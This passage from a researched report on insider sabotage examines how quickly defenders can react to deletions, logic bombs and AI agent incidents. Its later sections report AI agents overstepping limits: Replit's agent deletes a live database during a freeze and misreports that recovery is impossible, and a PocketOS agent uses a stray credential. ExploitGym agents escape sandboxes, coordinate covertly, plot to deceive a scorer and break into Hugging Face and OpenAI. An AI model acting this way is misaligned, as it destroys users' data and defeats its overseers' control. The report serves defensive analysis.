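Eaton's only chance to prevent the lockout therefore came while Lu still worked there. If the kill switch was in place by 4 August, along with the rest of his code, the company had at least 36 days to find it. During that time his other sabotage crashed servers, which gave his colleagues a reason to look at the code, much as a system error had led an administrator to Lin's bomb. Change control could have exposed the kill switch even earlier, because a reviewer would have had to ask why the company's login system depended on whether one named developer had an active account.

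An employer who doesn't know an account trigger is in place has no safe choice. Closing the account sets off the code, while leaving it open lets an angry employee do what Cornish and Nagaraju did. Employers can reduce the danger in a few ways, all of which take some preparation.

One precaution is to search for the trigger before disabling an employee's account. Code that watches an account has to refer to it somehow, so a search for the person's username, or for any program that checks whether a single account is enabled, might find it. The name of Lu's function nearly described its purpose, but a more careful programmer would have disguised both the name and the account.

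Before removing a departing employee's account, a company could also disable it on an isolated copy of the system and see what breaks, much as Olson moved the clock forward on his copy of Omega's server. This is a lot of work for each departure, but it may be worth it for the few people who can change the systems that everyone else depends on.

The company could instead leave the account enabled but make it useless by changing its password, ending its open sessions and removing its privileges. A trigger that checks only whether the account is enabled, as prosecutors described Lu's, should then not fire while someone searches for it. This fails if the trigger also checks for lost privileges or a long gap since the last login. Engineers can also keep an emergency login that does not depend on the central directory, so they can still get in to repair a lockout.

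Employers sometimes have time for such steps, as Omega did before it dismissed Lloyd. When they don't, closing the account is still safer than leaving it open for fear of a kill switch. Many of the saboteurs in CERT's collection got into the systems after their jobs had ended, while few insiders used logic bombs of any kind, and fewer still would have tied them to an account.

### What limited the harm

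Data that survived the attack probably limited the harm at Shionogi. The accounts do not mention backups, but the prosecutors' statement refers to the cost of restoring the network "to its prior condition", which the company could hardly have done without copies that Cornish had not deleted. The limits on his access did little to reduce the harm, since the servers he deleted made up most of the company's American computer systems.

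Cisco's customers kept their data because it was stored apart from the machines that Ramesh deleted. After the repairs, iTnews' *Cisco says WebEx is totally fixed now (except for two problems)* reported that some users could not see their old messages, but that the messages were still in the cloud and a software update would make them visible again. It is not on record whether Ramesh's key could also have deleted the stored data. In ITPro's *Ex-Cisco engineer charged with wiping Webex Teams accounts*, Cisco said it had since added safeguards but did not describe them.

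At NCS, the damage was limited to the test system because it was standalone, and the login Nagaraju used could not reach customer-facing systems. Within the test system nothing restricted him, and he stopped when he had deleted all the servers.

No source mentions anything at Eaton that limited the lockout once it began. The lockout was less destructive than the Fannie Mae bomb would have been because Lu chose a milder payload. A lockout leaves files intact, so engineers can undo the damage by finding the code and restoring the logins. The same trigger could have started a program that overwrote every disk, and the company would have depended on whatever backups Lu could not reach.

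## 2025 and 2026: insiders who used AI assistants

Nagaraju found examples for his deletion scripts through Google, and Ramesh searched for how to delete Amazon servers. By 2025 insiders could ask such questions of an AI assistant, a chat program that answers in ordinary language and writes code on request. With an assistant, unlike with an AI agent, a person decides what to do with the answer and carries it out.

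Court records describe almost minute by minute how Muneeb and Sohaib Akhter, insiders who used an AI assistant, deleted US government databases. A security company has described another such case without naming anyone.

### Two convicted hackers at Opexus

The Akhters are twins from Virginia who worked as engineers for a software company in Washington. Prosecutors call it "Company-1", but The Record's *Virginia brothers charged with hacking, deleting federal databases holding FOIA info* identifies it as Opexus. More than 45 federal agencies used its software to handle audits, investigations and public requests for government records under the Freedom of Information Act. Opexus kept some of the agencies' data on its own servers.

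Both brothers had been to prison for hacking. They pleaded guilty in 2015 to crimes that included conspiring to break into State Department computers. Opexus hired Muneeb in October 2023 and Sohaib in March 2024, after background checks that went back seven years. The convictions were more than eight years old, which would explain why Opexus missed them, although CyberScoop's *Opexus claims background checks missed red flags on twins* points out that a web search for either name would have found them.

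The convictions came to light when Opexus wanted Sohaib to work with the inspector general of the FDIC, the agency that insures bank deposits. The FDIC ran its own check and warned Opexus's security chief that the brothers were insider threats, according to Claims Journal's *Hack of Contractor Was at Root of Massive Federal Data Breach* (2025), a reprint of a Bloomberg report. Because of that warning, Opexus had a better reason than most employers to cut off access before dismissing anyone.

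### 18 February 2025, from 4:50 to 5:52 p.m.

Opexus fired the brothers at about 4:50 p.m. in an online meeting with its human resources staff. The times that follow come from the U.S. Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2026). They were allegations when a grand jury approved the indictment in January 2026, but Muneeb has since pleaded guilty to computer fraud and a jury has convicted Sohaib of conspiracy.

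At about 4:50 the company disabled Sohaib's Windows account. It had also shut off his remote connection to the network, so he couldn't get in when he tried at 4:55. Muneeb got in at about the same time and told his brother that he was still connected.

At 4:56 Muneeb opened a government agency's database, blocked other users from connecting to it or changing it, and deleted it. At 4:58 he deleted a live database belonging to the Department of Homeland Security. At 4:59 he asked an AI tool how to clear system logs after deleting databases.

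At 5:14 Sohaib said aloud, "They're gonna probably raid this place," and Muneeb answered that he would clean up. At 5:44 Muneeb asked the AI tool another question about clearing logs, this time for a particular version of Windows. By 5:52 he had deleted about 96 databases.

Then, between 6:22 and 6:28, he copied 1,805 files belonging to the EEOC, the agency that handles complaints of discrimination at work, from his company laptop to a USB drive. Closing his account would not have prevented this, because the files were already on the laptop. Three days later someone wiped both brothers' company laptops, and on 24 February Muneeb drove to Texas.

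Opexus had about six minutes between the dismissal and the first deletion, while Fannie Mae had roughly an hour and a half between Makwana's dismissal and his login. Six minutes is very little time to discover an open account, but Opexus could have closed both accounts before the meeting began. It later told CyberScoop that the terminations "were not handled in an appropriate manner" and that it had retrained its human resources staff. DTEX reports that IT workers linked to North Korea tried to get back into a blockchain company's main database and run destructive code after being dismissed, but failed because the company had already removed their access.

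### One database every 35 seconds

Deleting 96 databases in 56 minutes averages one every 35 seconds. Assuming an even pace, Opexus would have lost about 17 databases and kept 79 if someone had cut Muneeb off at 5:06, ten minutes after the first deletion. Cutting him off after half an hour would have saved about 45. Prosecutors give both a start and an end time for these deletions, whereas the same calculation for Shionogi, Cisco and NCS relied on a guess at how long the deletion took.

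The estimate above assumes an even pace, and there is some reason to doubt that. Claims Journal reports that Mandiant, a security firm brought in to investigate, found that Muneeb deleted 34 databases while he was still on the call with human resources. At the average pace, that would take about 20 minutes. Either the call lasted until about 5:16, which seems long for a dismissal, or he worked faster at the start. If the call had ended by 5:06, a ten-minute response would have come after at least 34 deletions, twice the estimate.

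Mandiant's total of "more than 30" databases is also far below the 96 in the indictment, perhaps because prosecutors had several more months to look.

The Justice Department's statements differ too. The department's *Federal Jury Convicts Virgina Man*, which announced Sohaib's conviction, says the deletions took "several hours". The indictment is more precise and probably right. "Several hours" may include the rest of the evening, since Muneeb was still packing files into an archive at 11:16 p.m. If the deletions took three hours, a ten-minute response would have limited the loss to about five databases.

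It is unclear whether Muneeb typed the commands or ran a script. The indictment uses the word "commands" for the deletions and doesn't mention a script. It does describe scripts he wrote for a later fraud, to test stolen passwords on a hotel chain's website. He therefore knew how to automate a task, and prosecutors mentioned scripts where they had evidence of them. The pace of the deletions also suggests a person typing or pasting one command after another, since a script might have finished in a minute or two. But that pace is an average, so he could have combined the two methods, for example by using a script for the first batch and single commands for the rest.

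### What the AI tool did for Muneeb Akhter

Prosecutors featured the 4:59 question prominently in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Two Virginia Men Arrested for Conspiring to Destroy Government Databases*, their December 2025 announcement of the arrests. The question shows less than it might seem to, because Muneeb had already deleted at least two databases by 4:59, and both of the questions with a recorded time were about hiding the deletions.

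The U.S. Department of Justice alleges more generally that the brothers used an AI tool when they did not know the database commands they needed, so it may also have helped with some of the deletions. But the indictment quotes only the questions, not the answers, so it is impossible to tell whether the tool gave good instructions, gave bad ones or refused.

The brothers did not need much teaching. They had finished degrees in electrical engineering at 19, then taken master's degrees in computer engineering and won a grant from the Pentagon's research agency for work on computer security. Muneeb could probably have found the same information with a search engine, as earlier insiders did, so the tool may have saved him a few minutes. Those minutes were of some use because his employer could disconnect him at any moment, but the tool did not speed up the deletion itself.

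There was also hardly any preparation to shorten. The indictment doesn't show the brothers planning the deletions before they lost their jobs. They had done other things that should have worried Opexus. On 1 February, Sohaib looked up the password of someone who had filed a complaint with the EEOC and gave it to Muneeb. If the company had noticed, it would have had grounds to close both accounts 17 days before the deletions. Even in its later review, Mandiant reported no malicious activity by the brothers beyond the events of 18 February.

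Prosecutors say the brothers deleted event logs, but investigators could still time Muneeb's actions to the minute, and his questions to the AI tool became evidence against him, much as Lu's searches had. A federal agency's analysis, quoted in Claims Journal, compared the brothers' tactics to those of "nation state actors". That comparison is hard to reconcile with the fact that Muneeb did not ask a chatbot how to cover his tracks until three minutes after he started deleting databases.

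### The verdicts and the missing records

Both brothers signed plea agreements in court on 15 April 2026. The judge questioned Muneeb first and accepted his guilty plea, which covered two counts of computer fraud and two of wire fraud, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *United States vs. Muneeb Akhter and Sohaib Akhter*. Late in the same questioning, Sohaib said no when the judge asked whether he was pleading guilty by his own choice.

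Sohaib later represented himself. The judge ruled in the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Virginia's *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2026) that prosecutors could show the jury the statement of facts Sohaib had signed, because he had agreed to allow this if he backed out of the deal. On 7 May the jury convicted him of conspiracy to commit computer fraud, password trafficking and possessing firearms as a convicted felon. He faces up to 21 years in prison. The court first set his sentencing for 9 September. The department's case page has since listed a sentencing hearing on 16 December 2026, without specifying which brother it is for. Neither appears to have been sentenced yet.

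Opexus told CyberScoop that it had helped customers restore what they lost, but it conceded in an internal report that some data was gone permanently. Several agencies told the public that records requests filed in the four days from 14 February were "lost". That was the Friday before a holiday weekend, so the last usable backup may have been made that day. At the Export-Import Bank, the outage affected every request submitted over the following month.

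A year after the deletions, the Senate HELP Committee (2026), which oversees health, education and labour, took up the case. Its chairman, Bill Cassidy, asked Opexus in a letter why it had not cut off the brothers' access at once and whether it had recovered the databases. It is still unclear how many of the 96 databases were fully recovered.

### DTEX's engineer and the borrowed password

The other case is the script that DTEX found when it reviewed the 60 days around an engineer's departure. DTEX says the engineer used AI chat tools to help write it. The case is anonymous and undated, and nobody outside can check the details, so it is much weaker evidence than the Akhter case. DTEX also sells monitoring software and uses the case to recommend that employers monitor their staff's AI conversations.

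According to DTEX, the engineer worked in a team that was being restructured and had missed a promotion a month before the incident. In the weeks before the layoff, the engineer's use of AI chat sites rose sharply. Many of the sites were not on the employer's approved list, but the employer had no technical controls to enforce the list. DTEX presumes the engineer chose at least one of them, a Chinese model, to avoid monitoring. Another possible reason is that some of the other tools had refused to help.

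In the conversations, the engineer asked for help getting into the company's Active Directory. The engineer also set up several virtual machines, one of which imitated Active Directory, probably for testing. The finished script would delete every user account in the company if the engineer's own account no longer existed. Lu's kill switch at Eaton had a similar trigger but only locked people out.

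The engineer needed a password to install the script. After searching the engineering and security departments' file names for three or four hours, the engineer messaged several employees. A junior member of the security team let the engineer read a confidential report on a penetration test, a staged break-in that a company orders to find its weaknesses. The report contained a password that gave broad access to the network and that nobody had changed after the test. The engineer put the script on a server during the last week before the layoff.

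The engineer's use of AI led investigators to the script. A reviewer began with the large number of alerts about chat sites and read the conversations, which pointed to the virtual machines. Investigators found the script on the first machine they examined, ran it on an isolated system to confirm that it worked, and then searched the company's servers for similar code. They found a copy on one server. DTEX says it previously had no technical evidence connecting the engineer with that server.

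DTEX does not explain why the script had not already gone off, given that the engineer had left. Perhaps the employer had disabled the account without deleting it. A script triggered by a missing account would then not have gone off until someone deleted old accounts, which could have happened on any day of the review.

### Does an assistant shorten preparation?

DTEX concludes that generative AI "compresses the time between grievance and working malicious code". This is plausible, since an assistant can draft and correct a short program in minutes, but DTEX doesn't report how many hours the engineer worked or estimate how long the script would have taken without AI. The preparation seems to have taken weeks. Without AI, Lloyd spent more than three months testing his code at Omega, and Makwana set up his attack on Fannie Mae in about 97 minutes. Investigators also found public code with a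 similar structure, so the engineer may have copied much of the script.

Writing code is only part of preparation, too. The engineer still needed hours of searching and a colleague's mistake to get the password.

When an insider prepares faster, how much time a defender loses depends on what the defender is watching. Suppose, with invented figures, that an insider needs ten days to write and test a logic bomb alone but one day with an assistant, and that the bomb then lies dormant for three weeks. The time in which someone could discover the plot falls from 31 days to 22. A nightly comparison of the servers with a clean record can find the bomb only once it is in place, so defenders who rely on it still have the full three weeks. A colleague who might have noticed the testing has one day instead of ten. But most of the saboteurs Claycomb and colleagues studied, years before these chat tools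 existed, gave less than a day of such warning anyway.

AI assistants could also help insiders fix some of the mistakes that have, by luck, protected employers. If Lin had asked one to check his code at Medco, it might have caught the error that kept the code from damaging the servers.

The skill that assistants supply may matter more than the time they save. Most of the saboteurs in the 2005 CERT study didn't use scripts or programs. If assistants let more people like them use scripts, some attacks that would have run at typing speed will run at machine speed. Neither the engineer in DTEX's account nor Muneeb Akhter shows this happening, because both were already technically strong. Muneeb had an AI tool available and still took 56 minutes. If he had asked it for a script that deleted one database a second, all 96 would have been gone before 4:58, and a ten-minute response would have saved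 none of them.

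## 2012 to 2026: the same speed without a human saboteur

The failure at Knight Capital in August 2012 was an accident. Knight, a firm in Jersey City, New Jersey, traded shares for its customers. In late July, its technicians installed new code in the program that sent orders to the stock exchanges. The program still contained an old function that nobody was supposed to use, and some orders triggered it when the market opened on 1 August. According to the SEC, which regulates American securities markets, the program could not detect when it had completed an order, so it kept sending more.

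Knight's program sent out more than four million orders in 45 minutes while trying to fill 212. The SEC's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* counts over four million completed trades in 154 stocks, or nearly 1,500 a second. Knight lost more than $460 million, about $10 million a minute. The Los Angeles Times' *Knight Capital’s massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (2013) says the losses nearly bankrupted the firm. A group of investors rescued it within days.

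Starting at 8:01 that morning, 89 minutes before the market opened, Knight's own system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the fault. Knight had not designed these emails as alarms, and staff did not usually read them. IBTimes UK's *Knight Capital Fined for $460m NYSE Trading Glitch* reports the SEC's view that the firm "ignored dozens of error messages".

A technician had put the new code on seven of the eight servers but missed the last one, and no second person had checked the work. During the 45 minutes, staff first responded by removing the new code from those seven servers, which set off the old function on them too. In Schwartau's formula, reaction time is the time spent ending the harm, but Knight's staff made the harm worse during part of it.

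### Atlassian and CrowdStrike

In April 2022, the Australian software company Atlassian wanted to remove an old app from some of its customers' sites. One team gave another the IDs of the sites instead of the IDs of the app. The script could delete either, and at 07:38 UTC on 5 April it began deleting the sites. By 08:01 it had deleted all 883 sites on its list, which belonged to 775 customers, at one every 1.6 seconds.

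According to Atlassian's own review of the incident, a customer reported a problem at 07:46, eight minutes after the script started. The company's monitoring raised no alarm, because the script used the normal procedure for deleting a site. Staff did not connect the complaints with the script until 08:53, which was 52 minutes after it finished. Stopping it after ten minutes would have saved about 500 sites. Atlassian had backups and lost little data, but it took up to two weeks to restore all customers, because it had no quick way to rebuild hundreds of individual sites inside a shared system.

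This case weakens the argument for change control a little. Colleagues had reviewed the script before it ran, and it had already worked on 30 sites. The reviewers checked what the script did, but not what the numbers on the list referred to. An automatic limit on deletions might not have helped either, since Atlassian had planned several hundred deletions that morning and a second person would probably have approved them.

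CrowdStrike sells security software that runs on its customers' computers. At 04:09 UTC on 19 July 2024 it sent an update that crashed Windows, and it withdrew the update at 05:27. In those 78 minutes the update disabled about 8.5 million computers, by Microsoft's estimate, or about 109,000 a minute. In its review, CrowdStrike attributed the failure to a bug in the program that checked updates before release, and said it had sent this kind of update to all customers at once instead of to a small group first.

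Withdrawing the file did not fix most of the computers that had already crashed, because they crashed again whenever they restarted. Technicians had to repair many of them one by one, as they had at UBS. CrowdStrike reported that about 99 per cent of its Windows customers' machines were back online by 29 July, ten days after the crashes.

| | Knight Capital, 2012 | Atlassian, 2022 | CrowdStrike, 2024 |
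|---|---|---|---|
| First sign | Error emails, 89 minutes before the first bad trade | A customer's report, 8 minutes after the first deletion | Crashes, as soon as computers loaded the file |
| Time until the harm stopped spreading | 45 minutes | 23 minutes, when the script reached the end of its list | 78 minutes |
| Damage | More than $460 million | 883 customer sites | About 8.5 million computers |
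| Recovery | A rescue by investors within days; most of the trades stood | Up to 14 days | About 99 per cent within 10 days |

In all three cases, a fixed program did the damage without AI or malice, and it acted faster than the people who could have stopped it. Knight's staff were at their desks, had the authority to switch the program off and wanted to, but they still needed 45 minutes, mostly to find out which of their own systems was at fault.

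### Replit and PocketOS

Replit sells an AI agent that writes and runs software from instructions in ordinary language. In July 2025 the investor Jason Lemkin was using it to build a business application and had told it not to make any more changes without his permission. The agent still deleted the live database, which held records on 1,206 executives and nearly 1,200 companies. It could do this because the application used one database for both development and live data. Replit's chief executive apologised and said the company would separate the two.

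Neither Lemkin nor Replit published how long the deletion took, but it was probably seconds, since a single instruction can empty a database. The agent told Lemkin that he could not restore the data, but the backup had survived, and the restore worked when he tried it. If he had believed the agent, he might have given up while the data could still be recovered.

A fixed script could have deleted Lemkin's database just as fast, but nobody had written one. Lemkin had asked for a freeze, and the agent added the deletion step by itself.

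The deletion at PocketOS, which makes software for car-rental businesses, is better documented, although most of the account comes from its founder, Jer Crane. In April 2026 a coding agent was doing a routine job in the company's test system when a login failed. The agent found another credential in an unrelated file and used it to delete a storage volume at the hosting company Railway. The volume held the live database, and the most recent backups were stored with it. Crane wrote that the deletion took nine seconds. The newest copy stored elsewhere was three months old, but Railway later recovered the data.

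Nobody can notice and stop something in nine seconds. The speed came from Railway's system, which carried out a single instruction from the agent, as Shionogi's console had done for Cornish. A script could have sent the same instruction, so the speed did not depend on the agent's intelligence. But when the agent's credential failed, it looked for a different one. A fixed script would have stopped with an error message, and PocketOS would have kept its database. Changing plans during execution in response to an obstacle is called adaptation, and here it turned a harmless fault into a serious one.

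### 1,200 agents and a message board

The largest case of adaptation on record is the break-in at Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and datasets. In July 2026 OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, was testing how well its models could hack. It started tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a set of exercises in which each agent has to break into a program through a specific flaw. Each agent was supposed to work alone in a sandbox, a closed-off system with no internet access. But they could all fetch software packages from the same store inside OpenAI.

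METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is the main outside account. METR, which evaluates AI systems, sent two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research to OpenAI for six days. They found that about 1,200 agents had made contact by leaving messages in the package store. The agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. An unreleased research model ran about 95 per cent of the agents involved, and GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells, ran the rest.

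None of the agents had the kind of grievance that CERT found behind most sabotage. Many had been given an exercise that could not be solved because the flaw provided did not allow a break-in. ExploitGym's designers estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of the exercises have this problem. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that in earlier training, OpenAI's models had sometimes been rewarded after getting an answer using a forbidden method.

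*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that the agents found a general way to cheat within four hours. They did not use it, because they had concluded from a published paper that an automatic scorer would read their records and reject any answer they had not earned. They then began several large joint projects to deceive this scorer, one of which led to the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI had never turned on such a check, so the agents could have submitted their answers on the first night and received full marks.

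According to METR, the agents mainly wanted clues about the scorer. Early accounts were simpler. OpenAI (2026) said on 21 July that its models had been after the test solutions, and Hugging Face inferred the same from its logs. METR's explanation is more convincing because its investigators could read the agents' reasoning.

### From the first sign to containment

The times below are in UTC. Most come from the table of events in OpenAI's August technical report, and a few come from METR and Hugging Face.

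| 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Around 26 May | An OpenAI team sees an agent using an improvised message board, and others reaching the internet without permission |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert. On-call staff trace it to an ExploitGym run and let the run continue |
| 5 July | After an outage, OpenAI finds that someone has taken administrator control of the package store, and takes it offline |
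| 7 July | Hacking tests resume with a rebuilt store |
| 8 July, 00:06 | Agents reach the internet again |
| 8 July, about 23:00 | An agent sets up what becomes the main message board |
| 10 July, 09:41 | An agent shares 14 working Hugging Face credentials |
| 11 July, 04:38 | Agents obtain the first internal data from a Hugging Face server |
| 11 July, 16:07 | Agents run their first command on a Hugging Face server |
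| 12 July, about 01:30 | Many agents stop at once, including all the main coordinators |
| 13 July, 14:14 | Last recorded action, after Hugging Face cuts off access |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the break-in, without knowing who was behind it |
| 19 July, 12:03 | A monitoring tool at OpenAI raises an alert about new activity |
| 19 July, 17:37 | OpenAI begins stopping the ExploitGym runs |
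| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents with the break-in and tells Hugging Face |

Staff had much more time to respond here than in any of the deletions, so speed played no part in the failure. Two weeks passed between the alert on 27 June and the first data taken from Hugging Face. The staff who handled the alert understood that agents were using the store as a message board, but decided that the run need not stop. When the store broke down a week later, the incident managers still did not realise that the message board existed or mattered. OpenAI concedes that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

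Hugging Face had less time, but still a fair amount. The first data leak was on the morning of Saturday 11 July. The first command ran on one of the company's servers eleven and a half hours later, and agents downloaded four private code repositories about 33 hours after that, at 00:50 on 13 July. The company has not published the hour at which it noticed. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on a Thursday, says "earlier this week", so the company probably noticed on Monday 13 July.

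Hugging Face's security tools detected signs of the attack while it was happening. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* explains that the alerts got too low a priority and that nobody connected them in time. Hugging Face has since changed its system so that a serious alert reaches someone within minutes on any day of the week. NCS also lost its servers over a weekend, because of a script run by one man.

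### The alert on 19 July

Hugging Face shut the agents out of its own systems on 13 July, but OpenAI's tests continued for another six days. On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the break-in had affected its data.

On 19 July agents attacked OpenAI itself. This was the closest the affair came to an insider case, since OpenAI had given the agents access to its systems and they used it to get more. A monitoring tool raised an alert at 12:03. At 14:43 agents used stolen credentials to read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for that tool. By 15:59 they had full control of one of the underlying machines, and at 16:48 an agent created an administrator account. Responders started stopping the runs at 17:37.

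OpenAI therefore had two hours and 40 minutes to act between the alert and the theft of the secrets, but it needed five hours and 34 minutes. With a response that slow, the critical detection point was 09:09, almost three hours before the alert. If OpenAI's staff had understood the problem as quickly as UBS's did, they might have acted in time.

Stopping the agents also took more than closing one account. Responders removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created, and they disabled 311 parts of the package store that agents had used for messages. OpenAI eventually removed the store from its research systems and shut down the research model.

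### How fast the agents worked

Hugging Face recovered about 17,600 of the attackers' actions. According to its timeline, quoted in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), the first occurred at 02:28 on 9 July and the last at 14:14 on 13 July, an average of one every 22 seconds. noze counts 7,677 actions on 11 July, the busiest day, an average of one every 11 seconds.

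This is slower than one might expect of several hundred agents. Muneeb Akhter deleted a database every 35 seconds, so the whole group, on its busiest day, acted only about three times as fast as he did. The agents' true rate must be higher, because the count covers only the actions that Hugging Face could recover, mainly from one outside machine that the agents had taken over. The comparison also favors Akhter because he knew exactly which databases he wanted and how to reach them, while the agents were looking for a way in.

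Most of the agents' attempts failed. Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, quotes the company's view that AI agents increase the number of routes an attacker can try and "the speed at which failed paths can be replaced". A person working alone would have needed to sleep between Thursday and Monday, and might have given up after the first few hundred failures.

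### Changes of plan

The clearest evidence of adaptation comes from OpenAI's attempt to fix the problem in early July. It rebuilt the package store, erased the messages and blocked the route the agents had used. A fixed script that relied on that route would have stopped working. On 6 July, three attempts to reach the internet failed. But by 00:06 on 8 July, at most a day after the tests resumed, agents had found another way out, and later that day they were leaving each other messages again by a new method. However, OpenAI says the research model had trained during the weeks when the earlier message board and internet access existed, so it may have learned to look for both.

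Once agents had working credentials on 10 July, they tried to open their own accounts on Hugging Face and asked for access to private datasets. Hugging Face rejected some of the agents as bots and did not answer other requests. One agent finally found a way to make a server return internal data early the next morning, 19 hours after the credentials appeared.

Finding the way in had depended on one agent's persistence. Once another agent had repeated the method and posted it, hundreds dropped what they were doing to join in. METR looked at 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours before the attack, and found that more than 90 per cent took part. Some coordinated, and others specialised in one part of the work. In under 13 hours they went from running a command on one server to having administrator control in several groups of servers.

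The attack continued after its coordinators stopped. METR counted eleven especially important ones, all of which had stopped by early on 12 July. The investigators do not know why, but suspect that some outside process ended them. Activity fell sharply, but the remaining agents carried on for another day and a half, and downloaded the private code about 23 hours after the coordinators had stopped.

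Cutting off access worked better. When Hugging Face cancelled the stolen credentials on 13 July, one agent told the others that its credential had stopped working. Another thought the errors came from an overloaded service and decided to wait. METR's transcripts show no agent regaining access.

Not all of the coordination was useful. Agents duplicated each other's work and clashed over shared tools, and they never managed to deceive the scorer in the period METR studied. METR says it is hard to tell how much the cooperation helped the agents and how much it distracted them.

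METR's account has weaknesses. The transcripts were so long that the investigators had to leave most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation, and they caught it making mistakes. They also had to reconstruct the times of individual actions, and OpenAI chose the dates they could examine. The main events are better supported, because Hugging Face's logs and OpenAI's table agree on them.

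### Whether a script could have broken into Hugging Face

A script could have carried out almost any single step of the break-in once someone had worked out how. The agents used scripts themselves, including one that ran on the captured servers and checked every five seconds for new instructions. But no script written on 8 July could have carried out the whole attack, because it would have needed credentials that agents found on 10 July and a method that one of them worked out on 11 July.

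Schneier on Security asks how the incident differs from the Morris worm, a program that a student released in 1988 and that spread across the early internet far faster than he intended. The question is fair legally, since both were experiments that got loose, but the technical difference is large. The worm carried a short list of ways to break into a computer, all written beforehand by its author, and administrators could stop it by closing them. OpenAI closed the agents' route on 6 July, but the agents found another.

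A skilled human team might also have gotten in, but probably not over one weekend with hundreds of members working around the clock.

The agents did much less damage than they could have. They ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and took credentials, some internal data and the four code repositories. The only customer content they opened was five datasets that appeared to relate to the exercises. Hugging Face found no changes to the models and datasets it offers the public. Adrien Carreira, who helped write the company's technical report, told Forlini that whenever an agent sent the cloud service a destructive command, the agent set it to simulate the result instead of carrying it out.

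The incident therefore doesn't show how fast agents would destroy a company's systems if they set out to. By the night of 11 July they had enough control to delete servers in bulk, which would have required only an ordinary script. Hugging Face would then have had only as long as the script took to run, as Cisco did in 2018, instead of the two days it had before the agents took its code.

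## 1960 to 2026: does automation or AI agency remove the time to intervene?

On 27 December 1959 Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, told a scientific meeting in Chicago that people could lose control of their machines simply by being slow. *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960) compared this to driving, where the car may hit a wall before the driver has seen the danger and reacted. A machine no more intelligent than its owner could still escape control if it finished before the owner understood what it was doing.

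Wiener added that a way to stop a machine is useless to people who do not know they should stop it. In one of his examples, a sorcerer's apprentice has made a broom carry water and can see the flood rising, but might drown while searching his master's library for the spell that ends it. In another, the owner of an automated bottle factory could stop production at any time, but learns six months too late that he should have, and the unsold bottles bankrupt him. In Schwartau's terms, the apprentice has a long reaction time and the factory owner has a long detection time, which can ruin him even if the factory is slow. In June 2026, OpenAI's staff were in much the same position as the factory owner when they saw an alert two weeks before the theft from Hugging Face and let the run continue.

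Wiener worried about unpredictability as well as speed. After 10 to 20 hours of practice, programs that learned to play checkers could already beat their programmers with tactics the programmers had not foreseen. Wiener thought such programs would be most dangerous where they also worked much faster than people.

Arthur Samuel, the IBM researcher who wrote the best-known checkers program, replied in *Science* on 16 September 1960. "A machine is not a genie, it does not work by magic," he wrote, as reprinted in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*. He argued that a machine has no will, and that any intentions it seems to have are the programmer's or follow from rules the programmer gave it.

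That describes a logic bomb well. The code at UBS had no will and carried out only Duronio's intentions, but it acted too fast for anyone to stop. Samuel's point about will therefore does not answer Wiener's point about speed. Samuel made an exception for rare malfunctions, but Knight Capital's program was following its instructions when it sent four million orders that nobody wanted.

Samuel returned to the subject two decades later, in comments on a paper that Wiener wrote in 1952. That paper traced the dangers of machines to "our own stupidities and shortcomings", which is close to what Samuel argued in 1960. In *The Future of Automatic Machinery*, Samuel (1981) called Wiener's later warnings an "almost paranoid obsession" and said that events had shown them to be largely unjustified. He listed computers' increased speed among the developments that Wiener could not have foreseen, and supposed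 in a draft that these developments would have made the obsession worse. He did not explain why people could still stop a faster machine in time.

Pessimists Archive, a newsletter about past fears of new technology, also concludes that Wiener's prophecies did not come true. That may be true of his prediction that machines would dominate people, but his warning about speed describes Knight's 45 minutes quite closely.

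### Scharre's damage potential

Paul Scharre, then at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, made Wiener's warning measurable in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (2016). The paper is about weapons that would choose and attack targets by themselves. It defines a system's damage potential as the damage the system could do after it starts to go wrong and before a person could correct it.

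Whether a person has time to intervene depends largely on the kind of control. With a human "in the loop", the machine stops after each task and waits for approval. With a human "on the loop", it carries on unless someone intervenes, and with a human "out of the loop", nobody can intervene until it has finished. Scharre warned that supervision can fail in practice if the machine works faster than its supervisor can react. A passenger who could in theory grab the wheel of a self-driving car at motorway speed in dense traffic has "merely the illusion of control".

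Scharre's other factors are how dangerous the task is, how fast the weapon attacks, how much ammunition it carries and how far it can reach. He gave no formula, but for deleted servers or databases his factors come to roughly this:

L = min(M, v × (D + R))

L is the number lost, M is the number the attacker can reach, v is the number deleted per minute, and D + R is Schwartau's detection time plus reaction time. L grows with v until it reaches M, when the attacker has deleted everything within reach.

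At Muneeb Akhter's average pace, a ten-minute response would have limited the loss at Opexus to about 17 of the 96 databases. At one database every six seconds, all 96 would have been lost before that response, and a faster script would have made a difference only if the defenders had also responded faster.

Scharre also asked what happens when many identical systems share a flaw. When eight F-22 fighter jets crossed the international date line on their first deployment to the Pacific, all their onboard computers shut down. A person supervising one aircraft could not have protected the other seven. UBS's branch servers had the same problem, although an insider had planted the flaw.

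### Writers in 2025 and 2026

Recent writers disagree about how much of this is new with AI. In *AI agents don't create new risk. They inherit it*, an opinion article for TechRadar, Cosgrove (2026) argues that agents amplify existing risks through the access they inherit. The PocketOS deletion fits this view well, since the agent used a credential that was already in a file.

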